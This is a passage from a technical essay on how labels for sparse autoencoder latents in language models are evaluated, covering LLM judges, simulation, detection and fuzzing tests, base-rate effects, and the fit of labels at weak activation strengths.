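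A language model, GPT-5-mini, then judged how "monosemantic" each list was. Its instructions were to name the theme in one to five words, or answer "none", and to give a score from 1 to 5. In a worked example, the phrases "color red", "poppy flower", "apple fruit" and "ferrari car" have the theme "red objects" and a score of 5.

The score makes up for some of what a short label leaves out. A list with multiple meanings should get a 2, and a list with only a vague or mixed theme should get a 3, so a judge who finds some label can still give less than full marks. But a 3 doesn't distinguish a vague theme from a mixed one. The instructions also tell the judge to look for indirect relationships, which encourages broad themes.

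A judge that sees only the list of poppies, apples and Ferraris can't tell whether "red objects" is the right theme. The theme is right if the unit also responds to other red things, such as red buses and red bricks. If the unit responds only to the three things listed, the theme is too broad and the unit might be better described as a mixture.

Gentile and colleagues' comparisons show that a coherent list of phrases can describe a direction poorly. When they chose the phrases most similar to a direction, the lists were highly coherent but captured only a narrow part of it. A method that aimed only to reproduce the direction did so well, but its lists were less coherent. Their preferred method chooses phrases for both accuracy and coherence, which partly explains its good coherence scores.

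The paper's appendix gives short labels for some of these lists, including examples of both problem types. One label is "miscellaneous", for a list that includes "glossy coated" and "pvc manufacturing". Another is "screening, restaurant", where the comma means "or".

The instructions in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) separate the questions more carefully. A language model receives an existing explanation of a latent and activating examples with the most active words marked. It scores from 1 to 5 how consistently the marked words express one clear property. It separately scores whether the explanation is "one clear, specific, monosemantic account" of the pattern, and records which examples match the explanation.

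These answers would describe the recipe latent more fully than a single verdict, provided that the examples came from its whole range. The label "recipes" is clear and specific, but only 40% of the examples match it. All of them match "recipes or chemistry procedures", but that label no longer gives a single account of the latent. The consistency score should be low with either label because it depends on the examples, which stay the same.

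## The label predicts when the latent fires

A label is a general claim about what makes a latent fire. A judge who checks it only against the examples on a page can't tell how well it fits other text. The argument for predictability is that nobody has shown a label to be true until someone has used it to predict where the latent fires in new text.

Researchers also want labels they can use on new text. Bricken and colleagues hope to watch for a particular latent firing, and to design inputs that make it fire. Both depend on knowing in advance what the latent responds to. So their first requirement for a useful set of latents is a description of when each one fires that makes sense on a diverse dataset, which might include artificial examples written to test it.

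A label can look plausible and still predict poorly when a neuron fires. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then tested whether each neuron fires on "all and only" the inputs that refer to the labelled concept, and reported high error rates even for the most confident labels.

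### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Suppose that a reader has only the label "words describing round or circular shapes", which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, a paper on training autoencoders, use as an example. One passage that activates this latent describes a tube as "cylindrical (or conical) with circular, rectangular or any desired cross section". The activation is about 17 on "cylindrical" and 55 on "circular". Researchers could ask the reader any of these questions about the passage:

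- Simulation: how strongly does the latent fire on each token? The reader writes a number for every token, and her score is the correlation between her numbers and the true activations. She would probably give "cylindrical" and "circular" similar numbers, and lose some marks for it.
- Detection: does this passage activate the latent? She only has to answer yes or no, and it doesn't matter which word she has in mind.
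- Fuzzing: does the highlighting fall on the right tokens? She might see the passage with "cylindrical" and "circular" highlighted, which is correct, or with "tube" and "section" highlighted, which isn't.

A language model usually reads the label and makes the predictions. Bills and colleagues introduced simulation for neurons, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed detection and fuzzing as replacements. They argue that because a latent is zero on almost every token, predicting whether it fires matters much more than predicting how strongly. Detection and fuzzing ask yes-or-no questions, which are also cheaper. For 100,000 latents and one choice of language model, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimate that either method costs about $600 to $700, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. The lower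 cost lets researchers test each label on more examples, including ones where the latent fires weakly.

A label that names the right token but leaves out the context should do better on fuzzing than on detection. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". With the label "the word 'stop'", a reader can tell whether the highlighting is in the right place, so the label does well on fuzzing. It does worse on detection if the test includes passages like "the train will stop here", because the reader will expect the latent to fire on those too. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores for this reason.

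In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 passages on which the latent stays at zero, so guessing would be right half the time. The label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another label, which begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored 0.68 and 0.56. The second label is vague enough to fit the inactive passages too, because they are also full of nouns.

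### The 540 predictions

Bricken and colleagues had used a version of simulation a year earlier, and they chose their examples with unusual care. The language model Claude 2 wrote a label for each latent. In a separate conversation, it used the label to predict the latent's activation on every token in 60 new examples, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each example was nine tokens long, which gives 540 predictions per latent. The score was a rank correlation, so it depended on how well Claude ranked the tokens by activation.

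Of the 60 examples, 30 came from across the latent's activation range, six from the top and 24 from the rest. Ten were random pieces of text, and the other 20 contained the tokens that activate the latent most strongly, but in other contexts. For example, one latent in the study fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, so its 20 examples would contain "the" in other kinds of writing. A label that mentioned only the word would wrongly predict that the latent fires on them.

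Claude predicted the activations of latents significantly better than those of neurons. When it predicted the same number for every token, usually zero, the correlation was undefined, and Bricken and colleagues recorded a score of zero. This rule matters because a latent's activation is nearly always zero, so it would otherwise be unclear how to score a reader who never expected the latent to fire.

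Only ten of the 60 examples were a random sample of text, so the score reflects how well a label does on a mixture the researchers designed, which is very different from the text a network normally processes. The same is true of Paulo and colleagues' half-and-half test. Neither group had much choice, since collecting 100 activations of a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would take about a million random tokens.

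### How a label can score 94.5% and still be nearly useless for finding the latent

The words "all and only" contain two separate requirements, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 100%. Written as probabilities, the two terms are:

$$\text{specificity}=P(\text{label applies}\mid\text{latent active})$$

$$\text{sensitivity}=P(\text{latent active}\mid\text{label applies})$$

The following numbers are invented. A latent is active on 1 token in 10,000. Its label applies to 90% of those tokens and to 1% of all the others. The label looks good, and on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens it is. A reader who follows it gets 90% of the active tokens right and 99% of the inactive ones, so her accuracy is

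$$\frac{90\%+99\%}{2}=94.5\%$$

Now suppose that she applies the label to a million tokens of ordinary text. The latent is active on 100 of them, and the label applies to 90 of those. The latent is inactive on the other 999,900, and the label applies to 1% of those, which is 9,999. The sensitivity is

$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}999}\approx 0.9\%$$

The latent is therefore active on fewer than 1 in 100 of the tokens to which its label applies. In the half-and-half test, 99% of her "yes" answers were correct. She answers the same way in both cases, but inactive tokens are so common in ordinary text that even a small share of them far outnumbers the active ones.

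The table shows how the same label scores as active tokens become rarer in the test. The last column gives the accuracy of a reader who ignores the label and always answers "no".

| Active tokens in the test | Accuracy with the label | "Yes" answers that are correct | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.5% | 98.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 98.1% | 90.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.9% | 47.6% | 99% |
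| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 99.99% |

Accuracy rises as the "yes" answers become less reliable, so it's a poor measure of the label at the bottom of the table. Correlation doesn't solve this problem. Yes-or-no predictions made with this label have a correlation of 0.89 with the latent's activity on the half-and-half test, but 0.09 on ordinary text.

The choice of inactive examples matters as much as their number. If the label applied to half of them, the reader would get those wrong, and her accuracy would drop from 94.5% to about 70%. As in the tests of the recipe latent, inactive examples drawn at random will rarely include such cases. With 100 random inactive tokens, she would make no false alarms in more than a third of tests, and the label would seem never to apply to inactive tokens. The latent would be active on at least half of the tokens that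 fit its label only if the label applied to no more than about 90 of the 999,900 inactive tokens. A sample of 100 random inactive tokens is too small to reliably distinguish such a label from one that applies to about a hundred times as many inactive tokens.

A small test can show that a label is wrong, as it did for the label about nouns, and it can rank labels that differ a lot. But a score of 94.5% doesn't justify saying that the latent will fire wherever its concept appears. EleutherAI makes a related complaint that simulation favours broad labels, because a reader given the label "the word 'stop'" could expect activity on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation.

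### Weighting by natural frequency

One possible remedy is to keep the designed mixture but weight each example by how common its kind is in ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues tried this and call it importance scoring. They give tokens from random examples a weight of 1 and tokens from the activation range a much smaller weight, based on how often the latent fires at that strength.

But their latents typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so almost all the weight goes to the ten random examples, where the latent hardly ever fires, and the other 50 examples barely affect the result. Bricken and colleagues found that many latents scored very close to zero, while the scores of neurons, which fire more often, fell less. They point out that a reader could now score well by predicting zero almost everywhere, as in the bottom row of the table. The highest-scoring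 labels under this scheme would be narrow ones that mostly help the reader predict when the latent doesn't fire.

The heavy penalty for false alarms, which Bricken and colleagues treat as a drawback, is partly justified, because a label that applies to 9,999 tokens where the latent does not fire predicts its firing poorly. But a single weighted score also gives almost no weight to the latent's few activations, which the label is supposed to explain. Reporting specificity and sensitivity separately avoids this. The label in the invented example would get 90% for specificity and 0.9% for sensitivity, so a reader could see which way it fails.

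For some labels, researchers can use ordinary text, without sampling, to measure how well the label predicts the latent's activity. Bricken and colleagues wrote short programs that estimate whether text fits a label, such as Arabic script, and ran them over 40 million tokens. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active (its specificity). The correlation between the program's estimate and the latent's activity was 0.74, far above the 0.09 for the invented label.

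Their other results show that a low correlation can come from a flaw in the label. For a latent that responds to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, the correlation was only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues think this is mostly because their program was too broad, since it also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a latent of their own. For the DNA latent, they looked at examples where the program and the latent disagreed. In all but two, the latent was responding to a DNA sequence that the program had missed, such as one with a space in it.

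Few labels can be tested this way. Bricken and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to analyse, and note that a program to detect text about fantasy games, for example, would be difficult to write. A natural sample also covers only one collection of text. When OpenAI published Bills and colleagues' work, it warned that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test, because a label describes a correlation and leaves out the mechanism behind it.

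### Other meanings of "specificity"

Specificity as defined above is a rate, but the rubric for Bricken and colleagues' human annotator uses "specific" to mean narrow. It includes the question "how specific is your interpretation of this feature?", answered on a scale from 0 to 3. A label can be high on one measure and low on the other. "Text" applies to everything that makes a latent fire, so its rate is 100%, but it is the least specific label anyone could write. "Recipes for lemon cake" is narrower than "recipes", but it has a lower rate if the latent fires on all sorts of recipes.

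*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, introduced a scale from 0 to 3 for rating how well an activating example fits the label, and used the ratings as a measure of specificity. Paulo and colleagues gave people a similar scale with four answers. The lowest was "Explanation not related to the text" and the highest was "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens", with "vaguely related" and "incomplete" in between.

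A rating like this allows for partial matches, which a yes-or-no rate can't. But an average can hide the fact that a latent has two meanings. If the label covers only the more common one, two thirds of the examples might get a 3 and the rest a 0, and the average would be 2, the same as if every example fitted fairly well.

Measured as a rate, the recipe latent's specificity is 40% with the label "recipes". The label would do fairly well on the rubric's question about narrowness. Ratings of individual passages would be high for recipes and low for chemistry procedures. Calling the latent "specific" could refer to any of these three measures, none of which reflects the 1,200 recipes on which the latent stays at zero.

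Paulo and colleagues use "sensitivity" and "specificity" differently from Bricken and colleagues, because they treat the label as a test for the latent rather than the latent as a test for the concept. For Paulo and colleagues, a label's sensitivity is the share of the latent's activating examples that the label catches, which is specificity in Bricken and colleagues' terms. When Paulo and colleagues write that labels based on top examples have "higher specificity, but lower sensitivity", they mean that these labels are better at ruling out inactive passages but miss more of the active ones.

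### When people make the predictions

Language models make most of the predictions in these studies, so researchers need some reason to think people would answer the same way. Jin and colleagues tested this with three people recruited from a university, whom they describe as having high-school-level English. The study covered 30 latents from two kinds of autoencoder. For each latent, each person read activating examples with the active words highlighted and summarized the pattern in one sentence of at most 30 words. They then picked which of 15 new passages they expected to activate the latent. Each person made 450 predictions in total.

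GPT-5-mini made predictions for the same passages, using labels that a language model had written. Its predictions matched the three people's in 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of cases. The average was 97.3%, or about 12 disagreements in each person's 450 predictions.

The 97.3% measures how often a person and the model gave the same answer, even if both were wrong. One of the passages that Jin and colleagues show for the "round or circular shapes" latent mentions the "eleventh round" of a competition. If a person and the model both took "round" for a shape, or both decided that it wasn't one, they would count as a match whether or not the latent fired.

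Agreement is also easy to reach when most passages have nothing to do with the label. In that example, about a third of the 15 passages clearly mention something round, and the others concern subjects such as Facebook and stock trading. Two readers who each said "yes" at random a third of the time would agree on 56% of passages. The observed agreement is far higher, so the model does seem to read labels much as people do. But the agreement provides little information about the borderline cases where a label is most likely to fail.

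Jin and colleagues also compared people's scores for each latent with the model's. The average correlation was lower, at 0.74, and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. For the two kinds of autoencoder in the study, the model's average score in the main evaluation was about 0.92, or roughly one mistake in 15 passages. When most latents score that close to the maximum, one different answer can change their ranking. The result therefore gives more support for using the model to estimate an average than for using it to judge a particular latent.

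The people in this study had seen the activating examples before they made their predictions, so a person could have recognised a new passage because it resembled one she remembered, even if her sentence described the pattern badly. Her success would show that she had learned what the latent responds to, as in the forced-choice studies with images, but not that her sentence alone was enough to predict when it fires. Giving each person's sentence to someone who hadn't seen the examples would test whether it was.

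Paulo and colleagues also involved people, but asked them to rate labels. The raters used the four-answer scale on 700 passages, covering 81 labels. Their ratings agreed best with the fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Fuzzing may have agreed best because the top answer on the scale is about token activation, and fuzzing is the yes-or-no test about tokens. These correlations suggest that a label that predicts well also tends to look right to people, though there are clearly many exceptions.

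### Why accurate prediction doesn't establish a single meaning

Some researchers go further and treat predictive accuracy as a measure of monosemanticity. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Redundancy*, which compares several autoencoder designs. They collect the passages that activate a latent most strongly and take these to represent its core meaning. A language model, Llama-3, then judges whether new passages are consistent with that meaning. The latent's score is the share of correct judgments. According to Xu and colleagues, a high score signifies "a single, coherent concept, which is the definition of high monosemanticity".

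The latent for tennis and volcanoes is again a counterexample. The passages that activate it most strongly would include both subjects, so the judge could correctly accept a new passage about either one and reach 100% accuracy. Zhang and Wang's objection to label-based tests applies here too, even if the judge never writes a label.

Another weakness of the test, as Xu and colleagues describe it, is that the new passage always activates the latent, so a judge who always answered "consistent" would get full marks. Their chart of results also has a group marked "not", which probably stands for passages that don't activate the latent. Including those passages would expose a judge who accepts everything, but it wouldn't show that the tennis and volcano latent has two meanings, since a judge can easily reject football reports and tax forms whether a latent has one meaning or two.

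The inference also fails in the other direction. Paulo and Belrose object that a low score can result from a bad label, and it can also result from a mistake by the judge. If the judge took the "stop" latent to fire only after "don't", it would wrongly reject every passage with "won't stop", which would lower the score without any change in the latent.

Xu and colleagues also test meaning more directly in the same paper. They took the latents that fired most strongly on the word "apples" in one sentence and looked for a concept shared by the five tokens that most activate each latent. They gave the latents labels such as "fruits" and "plural nouns", but marked one as "Polysemantic Feature" because they found no shared concept. A latent for tennis and volcanoes could fail this check and still get a perfect score from Llama-3. But with only five tokens, all of them could happen to be about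 tennis, and the latent would pass.

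## The label holds from weak to strong activations

Even if a rater reads 20 top examples instead of five, all of them could be about tennis. A rater who checks for consistency across activation strengths also reads weaker examples to see whether the label still fits.

This criterion matters because people apply labels to activations of every strength, whether they are watching for a latent to fire or explaining an output by listing the latents behind it. Weak activations often far outnumber strong ones, so a label that fits only the strongest may be wrong most of the time. It may also miss a second meaning, since Bricken and colleagues warned that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples.

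Top examples can show a pattern even when there is little to find. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences that activated it most in each of several text collections. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora ask what a song means. The top sentences from Wikipedia begin with a date and report an event, and in the ones from novels, characters take things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

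Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons (80%) and in 27 of the 33 sets for random directions (82%), which are arbitrary combinations of neurons. They did so in only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences (14%). Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the high rate for random directions partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It places similar ones close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

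Neuron 221's label fails on other collections of text, which is a different problem from failing at other activation strengths. A researcher who sampled the Quora questions at every strength could still miss the dated events. But the two problems are related. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. Had the researchers pooled the collections in those cases, the top ten would all have come from one collection, and a rater would have found the other ten only by looking at weaker activations.

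### The 14-point rubric

Bricken and colleagues built this criterion into their rubric. Their annotator, one of the authors working blind, first formed an interpretation of the latent or neuron from its logit effects and from examples in all the intervals. The annotator then scored single intervals against that interpretation:

| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
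| How well the highlighted tokens in the examples fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the output tokens that the latent raises fit it | 0–3 |
| If some raised tokens don't fit, whether a gap in effect size separates them from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

These points add up to 15, but the maximum is 14 because the two ratings for logit effects can total at most 3. The annotator can award the point for a gap only if some raised tokens don't fit, and in that case the other logit rating can be at most 2.

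The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median interval of a latent scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered a score above 8 "quite interpretable", though they called this threshold very subjective. They found that intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than those with weaker ones.

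A total can hide which part of the rubric produced it. Here are two invented latents, both labelled "names of rivers", with their scores for the same weak interval:

| Rating | First latent | Second latent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 3 | 3 |
| Fit of the examples | 5 | 2 |
| Fit of the raised tokens | 0 | 3 |
| Gap in effect size | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **11** | **11** |

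Every example of the first latent in this interval contains the name of a river, but the tokens it raises are unrelated to rivers. The second latent raises the names of rivers, but most of its examples in this interval are about something else. The label holds at this strength for the first latent and mostly fails for the second, but a reader can't distinguish the two latents from their totals alone.

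Only the rating for how well the examples fit has to change from one interval to the next, because the interpretation covers the whole latent and the list of tokens the latent raises is the same at every strength. The other ratings can contribute up to 9 points, so an interval could score above the threshold of 8 without containing a single example that fits. In practice, such an interval would probably also lower the annotator's confidence in the interpretation. A score of 12 is more informative because it requires at least 3 of the 5 points for the examples. At least half of the latents' intervals therefore fitted their labels moderately well or better.

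The annotator scored 412 intervals across 162 latents and neurons, or about 2.5 of the 11 intervals for each. That is enough to compare strong intervals with weak ones on average, but rarely enough to find the activation strength at which a particular label stops fitting.

Even a latent whose label holds at every activation strength can be trivial. Bricken and colleagues trained another autoencoder on a copy of their language model with shuffled weights, which removed what the original had learned. Many of the resulting latents fire on a single token, such as "span" or "nature", even in their weakest activation intervals. They are more consistent in this than the latents from the real model. So the criterion can identify a label that fits only the top examples, but it doesn't show that the latent reflects anything the network has learned.

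### Checking every activation with a program

An annotator can read only a few examples from each interval, but the programs that Bricken and colleagues wrote for concepts such as Arabic script can check every activation. For a piece of text *s*, such a program estimates how much more likely the text is under the concept than in the data as a whole:

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{concept})}{P(s)}$$

For Arabic script, the fraction is easy to calculate because, by Bayes' rule, it equals P(Arabic | *s*) divided by P(Arabic). If every character in the text is Arabic, the fraction is about 770, since only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script. If even one character belongs to another script, the program treats the text as almost certainly not Arabic.

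Because every token had a score, the researchers could see how the Arabic latent's specificity changes with activation strength. Specificity is 81% overall, but it ranges from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% above a strength of 5.

Even 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the training data. If the weakest activations were pure noise, the two shares would be about the same. The overall share is 81%, so at most about a quarter of the active tokens could come from ranges where the share is as low as 25%, and that would require all the others to be in Arabic script.

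*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) shows a similar pattern with an even simpler proxy. It counts the tokens in each activation range of a latent that responds to apostrophes. Most of these tokens are apostrophes, particularly in the higher ranges. This method doesn't need a program to judge the text, but it works only for latents that fire on a small set of tokens.

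When the share falls at low strengths, the stand-in may be part of the reason, as it was for the DNA latent. Bricken and colleagues' program for Hebrew script had trouble with strong activations too, because it rejected spaces and punctuation, which Hebrew shares with other scripts. So someone has to read some of the rejected examples before concluding that the label no longer fits.

No simple program can detect a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, because a passage can discuss the bridge without naming it. Templeton and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents on their scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). They had picked these latents because the labels were straightforward.

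The ratings were high for strong activations and fell as the activations weakened. Nearly all the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent are on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones are on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. A latent for transit infrastructure, such as trains, ferries and tunnels, also fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. Few people would predict this from the label, though it's possible to see a connection.

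### An intruder from the same latent

The intruder test can assess weak activations without a label. Paulo and Belrose report that people found the intruder 78% of the time in the highest activation deciles, compared with 65% over all deciles. Accuracy in the lower deciles was still well above the 20% expected from guessing, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable latents.

Weak examples therefore tend to have something in common with each other, but not necessarily with the strong ones, as the recipe latent showed.

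Paulo and Belrose changed the test to compare activation strengths directly. All five passages now activate the same latent, but four come from one decile of activation strength and the intruder comes from another. The rater has to find the intruder. High accuracy means that examples of different strengths look different.

They predicted the results for two simple kinds of latent. If a latent is monosemantic and its concept is either present or absent, strong and weak examples should look much the same, and accuracy should be close to 20%. If the concept comes in degrees, neighbouring deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. It also shouldn't matter whether the intruder is the strong passage or the weak one.

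The rater in this version was a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. It did best at finding a passage from the lowest activation decile among four from the highest, with 51% accuracy. When it had to find a strongly activating passage among four weak ones, its accuracy was only about 13%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

The 51% rules out the idea that most of these latents are monosemantic and respond to concepts that are simply present or absent. Some may respond to concepts that come in degrees, but Paulo and Belrose found no clear evidence that any do so perfectly, because accuracy depended heavily on which passage was the intruder.

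The 13% also suggests that the recipe latent isn't typical. A good rater would find one recipe among four chemistry procedures as easily as the reverse, so if weak deciles usually had a clear subject of their own, strong intruders would be easy to spot.

A more likely explanation is that weak examples are only loosely related. Four strong examples share an obvious subject, so a weak one stands out. Among four weak examples, the strong one may show the pattern most clearly, and Llama may then choose the weak example that fits that pattern worst. If it did this in 35% of rounds and guessed at random in the rest, it would be right 13% of the time.

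People might do better than Llama. Its accuracy on individual latents in the ordinary intruder test correlated with people's at 0.77, which makes it a fair but imperfect substitute. Paulo and Belrose also tried a much smaller model that compares whole passages by their general content. It could barely distinguish one decile from another, apart from the highest. They suspect that the deciles differ mostly in the tokens that activate the latent, while the surrounding text is similar. A rater who skims the passages for their subject could therefore miss a real change in what the latent responds to.

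### Counting activations or adding them up

Some researchers accept that labels fit weak activations badly but argue that this matters little. Templeton and colleagues write that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, so they aren't too concerned about poor specificity for weak ones. Bricken and colleagues make the same argument with stronger support, because their model has only one layer and a latent's effect on the logits is therefore roughly proportional to its activation. An activation of 6 has about 12 times the effect of an activation of 0.5. They say there are good reasons to expect something similar in larger models, but no conclusive argument.

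An invented example shows how much this reply can change the verdict on a label. A latent has 1,000 activations, 800 weak and 200 strong. The label fits 30% of the weak ones and 98% of the strong ones. Within each group, the activations that fit the label are as strong on average as those that don't.

| | Weak | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of activations | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Mean activation | 0.5 | 6 | 1.6 |
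| Total activation | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Number that fit the label | 240 | 196 | 436 |
| Total activation that fits the label | 120 | 1,176 | 1,296 |

By count, the label fits 436 of the 1,000 activations:

$$\frac{800\times 0.30+200\times 0.98}{1{,}000}\approx 44\%$$

By total activation, it fits 1,296 of 1,600:

$$\frac{400\times 0.30+1{,}200\times 0.98}{1{,}600}=81\%$$

The second calculation gives each activation a weight equal to its strength. Bricken and colleagues did the same for the Arabic latent, using a histogram known as an expected value plot, and found that most of its total activation came from Arabic script. (The 81% reported for that latent is a count, so it can't be compared with the 81% here.)

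The Golden Gate Bridge latent prompted a disagreement over whether to count activations or add up their strengths. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, points out that text at the latent's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge according to Anthropic's own ratings. The post estimates by eye that under 10% of activations fit the label, and it compares naming the latent after its strongest examples to naming water "the drowning liquid". A reader replied that strength matters and proposed dividing the total activation on Golden Gate Bridge text by the latent's total activation, which is the second calculation above.

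Both figures are correct, and which one a researcher needs depends on what the label is for. The post's example is an alarm that shuts an AI system down whenever a latent for code errors fires too much. A false alarm is equally disruptive however weak the activation that caused it, so the researcher needs the count. If an alarm sounded every time the latent in the table activated, 564 of the 1,000 alarms would be false.

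Ignoring weak activations would reduce false alarms but increase misses. If the alarm responded only to the strong group, it would sound 200 times, and only 4 of those alarms would be false. It would also miss 240 of the 436 activations that fit the label, or 55%. The post warns of the same trade-off.

Total activation is usually the better guide to why a model produced a particular output. But the reader who proposed this measure also saw a problem with dismissing weak activations. A later part of the model might combine the Golden Gate Bridge latent with one for positive sentiment. A researcher who understood only the Golden Gate Bridge latent's strong activations couldn't explain what that later part does when the latent fires weakly.

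Weak activations might also matter because there are so many of them. In Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders, up to about 300 latents are active on an average token, and if most of them are only weakly active, their combined effect could be large. But Templeton and colleagues report that setting weak activations to zero improved specificity without greatly increasing the autoencoder's reconstruction error. This is decent evidence that weak activations can be removed, though a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the model behaves the same way.

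Setting weak activations to zero also changes the latent that the label describes. The label "fires on the Golden Gate Bridge" may be true only of activations above the threshold. A researcher who relies on this narrower claim should report the threshold and how many activations fall below it.

For pages like Anthropic's, which show raters samples from equal intervals, the post similarly suggests printing the share of activations in each interval. If all the weak activations in the invented example fell in the lowest interval, a rater who saw "80% of activations" beside it would know that this one bad interval contains more activations than all the others combined.

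### Noise, a slightly wrong direction or a graded concept

Whether a poor fit at low strengths should count against a latent also depends on the cause, and Templeton and colleagues suggest several that lead to quite different verdicts.

One cause of weak activations is interference, a form of noise. A network with more concepts than neurons can't give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others, so text about one concept can slightly activate the latent for another. If this were the only cause, the weak examples would be a jumble of unrelated text, and a researcher could reasonably discard them. The Arabic latent suggests that weak activations usually have other causes too, because even its weakest activations fall on Arabic script far more often than expected by chance.

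Another possibility is that the autoencoder has learned a slightly wrong direction. Bricken and colleagues note that if a latent lies at a slight angle to the direction they would like to have found, its errors can show up at low strengths. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that recipes and chemistry procedures have directions at right angles, and that the latent points mostly towards recipes but leans θ degrees towards chemistry. Then its activation is roughly

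$$f\approx r\cos\theta+c\sin\theta$$

where *r* and *c* are the strengths of the recipe and chemistry concepts in the text. With an angle of 15 degrees, a recipe of strength 8 gives an activation of 8 × 0.97 = 7.7. A chemistry procedure of strength 7 gives 7 × 0.26 = 1.8. The top examples are all recipes, and chemistry appears only near the bottom, which is how the recipe latent behaves.

If this explanation is right, the weak activations reveal a real flaw that better training might fix. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) attributes the flaw to a common training setting, the average number of latents that may be active on each token. If this number is wrong, latents mix concepts that tend to occur together. The paper finds that it is too low in most commonly used autoencoders. If so, slightly wrong directions may be widespread, and a latent's weak examples would be a good place to look for them.

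Weak activations may also be correct, since a latent might represent a concept that comes in degrees, or the model's confidence that the concept is present. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, which are related to the bridge but less central. A rater who asks only whether each passage is about the bridge will mark these activations as errors.

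In that case, the label needs to change. "The Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, other San Francisco landmarks" would fit more of the activation range. Templeton and colleagues also consider it plausible that a slightly inaccurate label fits poorly mainly at low activations. But a researcher can make almost any latent seem interpretable by adding its weak examples to the label, as in "recipes and, more weakly, chemistry procedures".

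One way for raters to tell a graded concept from a slightly wrong direction is to look at passages from the middle of the activation range. If the concept is graded, passages should gradually become less central examples of it as the activation falls. If the latent leans towards a second concept, passages about that concept should appear fairly suddenly below a certain activation, with few that are partly about each. A rater who sees only the top and bottom intervals would miss this difference.

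Another approach allows a latent to have different meanings at different strengths, provided that their activation ranges don't overlap. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* introduces a concept separability score, which measures how much the distribution of a unit's activations differs between concepts. The score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and highest when they don't overlap.

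Among the passages that activate the recipe latent, chemistry procedures always activate it below 2 and recipes at 2 or above, so the two distributions don't overlap. On those passages the latent would get the highest possible separability score, and someone who knew the cut-off could name the subject correctly every time. The latent would still fail the test of consistency across strengths, because it would need one label below 2 and another from 2 up.

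## Whether a latent needs a label, and whether a bad label counts against it

The dispute over whether the recipe latent should have one label or two assumes that a latent should have a label at all. A latent needs a label to be describable, but it can be coherent without one. If a latent has to be describable, a bad label may be a reason to doubt the latent, but if people only have to recognize the pattern, the problem is only with the label.

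### Counting an explanation in bits

Paulo and Belrose attribute the demand for a short label partly to Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*. That paper treats an autoencoder as a way of sending a message. Suppose that a researcher wants to send a network's activations to a friend. She could send every number in the activation vector. Or she could send the autoencoder's list of directions once and then, for each token, say which latents are active and how strongly. The description length is the number of bits she has to send, and by Occam's razor the shorter description is better. Once the list of directions has been paid for, each token costs at most about

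$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

where *L*₀ is the number of active latents, *D* is the number of latents in the autoencoder, and *B* is the number of bits needed to state one activation. For an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits for each activation, this comes to about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation vector directly would take 5,376, although the autoencoder's version loses some information.

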